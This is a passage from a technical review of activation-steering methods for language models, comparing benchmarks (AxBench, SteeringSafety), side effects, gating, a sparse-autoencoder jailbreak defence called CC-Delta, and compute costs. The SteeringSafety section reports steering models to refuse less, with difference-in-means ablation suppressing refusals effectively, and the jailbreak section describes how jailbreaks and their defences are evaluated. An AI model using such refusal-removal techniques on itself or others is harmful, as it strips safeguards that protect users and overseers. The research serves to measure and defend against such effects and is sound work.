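*AxBench* tested twelve methods on the same tasks, whereas most steering papers test their own method on tasks they chose themselves. Its 500 concepts came from the feature descriptions of public autoencoders for Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses as negative examples. The steered model then answered ten new instructions per concept, five used to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result.

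A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore scores 0. But the relevance rating covers only the topic, so a factually wrong answer can still get full marks.

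Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. The only steering method that could compete with them was ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Autoencoder features did worse than difference in means, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own feature lists. (Wrong feature labels may explain part of this, as Jørgensen and Hansen argue.)

The ranking was different for detecting whether a text contains a concept, where simple methods such as difference in means did best. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be a poor steering vector. A conditional intervention uses a detector as its gate and a steering vector to make the change, so it may require a different direction for each.

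### The best results since then

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models, using AxBench's scoring and new training examples. The table shows how much some of these methods raised the score above that of the unsteered model, on English instructions and 50 concepts:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR (gated vectors at every layer) | 0.95 | 1.18 |
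| Prompt written for each concept | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| S-PSR (gated vector at one layer) | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (learned changes at four layers) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| RePS (trained vector, no gate) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Random direction | −0.01 | 0.03 |
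| AUSteer (ten rescaled activations) | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A-PSR and S-PSR are trained to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. A-PSR beat both kinds of prompt in both models, so steering has overtaken prompting on AxBench's measure. The gate may not be the reason, because S-PSR also has one and did only slightly better than RePS in the larger model and much worse in the smaller one.

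A-PSR's lead also depends on having enough training data. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, prompting was ahead again, by 0.79 to 0.63 in the smaller model and 1.06 to 0.91 in the larger. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose each method's strength using the evaluation data, which may slightly favour methods with an adjustable strength.

AUSteer, the only method in this comparison that selects individual activations, did no better than a random direction on AxBench, although it beat CAA and SADI on multiple-choice tasks in its own paper. One likely explanation is that rescaling only amplifies existing activity, and a question about cooking may produce almost no activity related to bridges. If this is right, SADI should also do badly on AxBench. The result is weaker evidence against sparsity, because DSI also changes few neurons, but does so by adding to them, and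 it did well on the same kind of test.

### Does the improvement come with more side effects?

AxBench's score covers only the response to one instruction. Yang and colleagues also measured eleven side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, strict instruction following, social bias, false refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. They expressed each change as a percentage of the measure's range and averaged the results. At its best strength, A-PSR worsened these measures by an average of 11 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger.

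No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt while causing fewer side effects on average. This average weights the eleven measures equally, which is arbitrary, so the comparison was repeated with a million random weightings. When all weightings were equally likely, the result held in more than 99.8% of cases. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it held in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

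A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt, so prompting isn't better in every respect. Yang and colleagues see such strong effects as a remaining advantage of steering, but a more forceful prompt can produce them too. In the larger model, the fixed template, which demands content about the concept even if it makes no sense, raised the concept rating by 1.45, compared with 1.41 for A-PSR and 1.08 for the written prompt, but it made the answers less relevant.

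Side effects can also grow when the inputs differ from the training data. In the smaller model, a difference-in-means vector computed from English examples raised the concept rating by 0.31 both in English and, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Testing only the target behaviour would have missed the larger side effects in the other languages. Relevance fell by 0.27 in English but by 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English but by 0.58 in the others.

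### SteeringControl: effects on other behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering one behaviour affects others. The benchmark, which first appeared in September 2025 as SteeringControl, covers 18 datasets in nine areas. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The researchers steered each model to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They compared five methods, all of which use dense directions. Three, including CAA, add a vector. The other two, DIM and ACE, find a direction by difference in means and remove the hidden state's component along it. ACE then resets that component to its average on negative examples.

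Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets that the method was not supposed to affect. Changes of +3, −4 and 0 points give √(25/3) ≈ 2.9. Because squaring removes the difference between gains and losses, Siu and colleagues also measured them separately and found that harmful changes made up 84% of the squared total.

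Here is the entanglement, in percentage points, between each steered behaviour and the other areas:

| Affected area | Refusing less | Hallucinating less | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as flattery | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
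| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning changed by only about one percentage point in each case, so testing only with exam questions would have missed most of the harm. Some effects were also hard to predict. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political answers to the left by up to 28 percentage points and another's to the right by up to 25.

DIM and ACE suppressed refusals most effectively, closing more than half of the gap except in Gemma. Their effectiveness was 4.6 to 9.7 times their entanglement. Such ratios can be misleading when both numbers are small. For example, one method had a ratio above 7 for bias in two models, although no bias intervention closed as much as 20% of the gap.

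### What the gate adds

Siu and colleagues ran each method in three settings. The standard setting discards any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. The second drops this filter. The third replaces it with a CAST gate, which applies the intervention only to prompts that pass a similarity test.

Removing the filter made steering more effective for refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. For refusal, adding the gate kept the extra effectiveness and brought entanglement back to nearly the standard level. The gated and ungated versions used the same layers and strengths, so this drop in entanglement is direct evidence that the gate reduced side effects. Gated steering was usually also the most effective setting for hallucination, with only slightly more entanglement than the standard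 setting.

Gating did not eliminate side effects, though. Gated steering meant to keep Llama closer to the information in its prompt still made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

Gating worked poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the gate opening too often, because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions they used to calibrate it. Their accuracy figures only partly support this explanation, because the implicit-bias gate was at least as accurate as the hallucination gates, which worked well. Averaged over methods and models, F1 (which is 1 for a gate that opens for every target prompt and no others) was 0.97 for refusal, 0.90 for implicit bias, and 0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of hallucination.

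The question format may explain the difference. The implicit-bias prompts were multiple-choice, and a gate can separate those from ordinary instructions without detecting bias. Such a gate would also open for multiple-choice questions on other subjects, which make up much of the benchmark.

### Sparse features as a defence against jailbreaks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares dense steering with sparse-feature steering. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The paper's defence, CC-Delta, compares autoencoder features at the words of the harmful request when the request stands alone and when a jailbreak surrounds it. CC-Delta selects the features that change most consistently and adds the average difference back, which moves the model toward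 the state in which it refuses.

The researchers trained CC-Delta on five types of attack and tested it on those and seven others, using two Gemma models, one Llama model and one Qwen model. For comparison, they built a CAA vector from the same training prompts. They looked for the safest settings that kept the loss of knowledge, instruction following and fluency below a given limit.

CC-Delta offered a better trade-off than CAA in all four models. It preserved the three abilities better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the twelfth. Its advantage held for the unseen attacks and for one that adapts its prompts to the model's responses. Its main drawback was weaker instruction following. In three of the four models, a defence that fine-tunes the weights achieved greater safety, but its strength can't be adjusted afterwards.

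These results support choosing features carefully, but they don't show that an intervention should change few coordinates. Assogba and colleagues prove that, for any fixed settings, CC-Delta is equivalent to adding one dense vector to the residual stream, so it differs from CAA only in which vector it adds. In Llama, when they removed both the word-by-word comparison and the statistical filter, safety stayed high but the model's other abilities collapsed, even though the method still used autoencoder features.

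The comparison also slightly favours CC-Delta. Where more than one layer was available, the researchers chose the one that worked best for CC-Delta and also used it for CAA. CC-Delta has two settings to adjust, the number of features and the strength, while CAA has only the strength. Effective defence often required tens to hundreds of features, which may be one reason earlier attempts with a handful gave disappointing results.

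### Storage and running cost

A steering vector consists of d numbers. A T-Patcher patch has a key, a bias and a value, so it needs 2d + 1 numbers. At d = 4,096, 1,000 patches add 8.2 million parameters, about 0.12% of a 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, the patches take 16 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for a single steering vector. DSI with 64 neurons needs 64 positions and 64 numbers.

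None of these methods slows the model noticeably. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations to generate one token, and adding a vector takes only 4,096 more. Computing 1,000 patches takes about 16 million, or roughly 0.12% of the total. CAST adds one comparison per prompt. An operator can build the head and neuron versions of SADI into the weights, and after that they add no computation.

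Autoencoders are much larger. The one Assogba and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, and its two matrices hold about 940 million numbers, more than a tenth as many as the model. Steering through an autoencoder took 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds per token, 13 to 29 times as long as adding a vector. If the model otherwise takes 20 milliseconds per token, this slows it by 4–11%. The operator can avoid this delay by computing the equivalent dense vector once, but only if the change is the same for every input. A method that responds to current feature activations still has to compute at least some of them as it runs.

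LLM-CAS needs the most computing resources on written answers. Before it can start on the final answer, it must generate a complete first answer, get a judge's scores and run several extra passes for the attributions, which at least doubles the waiting time. A judge as large as the main model also doubles the memory required, unless the two share weights.

Testing an intervention can take far more computation than building it. Computing a difference in means takes minutes, but Siu and colleagues estimate one to three hours on a single GPU for each combination of method, model and target behaviour, including the tests for side effects.

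### Do fewer coordinates mean fewer side effects?

The argument for sparse interventions is that the coordinates they leave unchanged can't directly cause side effects. The standard objection is that each coordinate can serve many functions, so changing a few coordinates may still disrupt many functions.

A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that steering has to raise one readout by 1, and that this readout weighs 100 coordinates equally, at 0.1 each. One can add 0.1 to each of the 100 coordinates or 10 to just one of them. Suppose also that the model has many unrelated readouts, each of which weighs 10 random coordinates out of 4,096, at about 0.32 each:

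| Change | Unrelated readouts affected | Typical effect on those |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates | 22% | 0.03 |
| 10 in one coordinate | 0.24% | 3.2 |

The sparse change leaves nearly all unrelated readouts alone but affects a few of them about 100 times as strongly as the spread-out change does. Its average squared effect over all readouts is also 100 times as large. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models seem to damp small disturbances, which would favour the spread-out change. If the target readout instead depended on only one coordinate, a change of 1 there would be enough, and the sparse change would clearly be better.

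The case for sparsity is therefore strongest where individual coordinates correspond to functions. The best candidates are the activations inside feed-forward layers, where Arora and colleagues found small circuits. Residual-stream coordinates are much weaker candidates, and removing 84% of a refusal vector's entries slightly worsened Gemma's predictions of ordinary text.

DSI's results may reflect such shared functions, since some neurons appeared in most of the sets, whatever the concept. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain entanglement, because features that share neurons would move together, but they stress that they have not tested this. If they are right, using fewer neurons would not by itself separate the features.

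Some side effects seem to come from the meaning of the steering direction. In Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues found that weak steering toward some concepts slightly improved scores on the MMLU exam benchmark, while steering the other way removed the gain or lowered the scores. If weak steering acted only as a random disturbance, both directions should have had similar effects. A mask can't prevent these side effects if the target behaviour and the affected ability depend on the same information.

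### Are sparse interventions easier to understand?

A list of 64 neurons is easier to inspect than a vector with 4,096 entries. A researcher can switch off each neuron in turn and look up the texts that activate it. But the neurons' effects can interact, and there are 2,016 pairs to check. A short list also doesn't explain what the neurons do, especially if each responds to several unrelated things.

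Autoencoder features come with descriptions, which makes them easier to work with. But a description may be wrong, or may describe what activates the feature but not its effect on the output. CC-Delta's hundreds of features are hardly a simple explanation of a jailbreak, although researchers can study each one separately.

Conditional interventions, whether dense or sparse, let an operator record every input that opens the gate and check whether it should have. With T-Patcher, each patch also corresponds to a known mistake, so the operator can trace an unwanted change to one correction and remove it. This doesn't explain how the patch's 4,096-entry value works inside the model, but it may be more useful to someone maintaining a system than knowing which neurons changed.

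### Missing comparisons

No experiment seems to compare SADI, LLM-CAS, T-Patcher and CAST on the same model and tasks. Yang and colleagues list SADI in their catalogue of methods but did not test it, and they do not list the other three. Luo and colleagues compared SADI with CAST, but their versions of CAA and ITI changed far more of the model than usual. The comparison of LLM-CAS with SADI uses copied scores and omits SADI's best version. Researchers have tested T-Patcher mainly against other ways of correcting facts, so nobody knows how its trained gate would perform with an ordinary refusal vector.

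To separate the effects of sparsity and gating, researchers would need to test four versions of one intervention: the full vector, the vector with a mask, the vector with a gate, and the vector with both. Before comparing side effects, they would need to set the strength of each version so that all four change the target behaviour equally. The published experiments usually change the mask, the training objective and the strength at the same time. The gated experiments of Siu and colleagues used only dense directions, so they cover only the two versions without a mask.

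Another missing baseline is gated prompting, which would run the same test on each request and, if the request passes, add an instruction to the prompt instead of a vector to the hidden state. Prompting did so well in the comparison by Yang and colleagues that this baseline is worth testing. It would show whether the benefit of conditional steering comes from the vector or just from choosing when to intervene.
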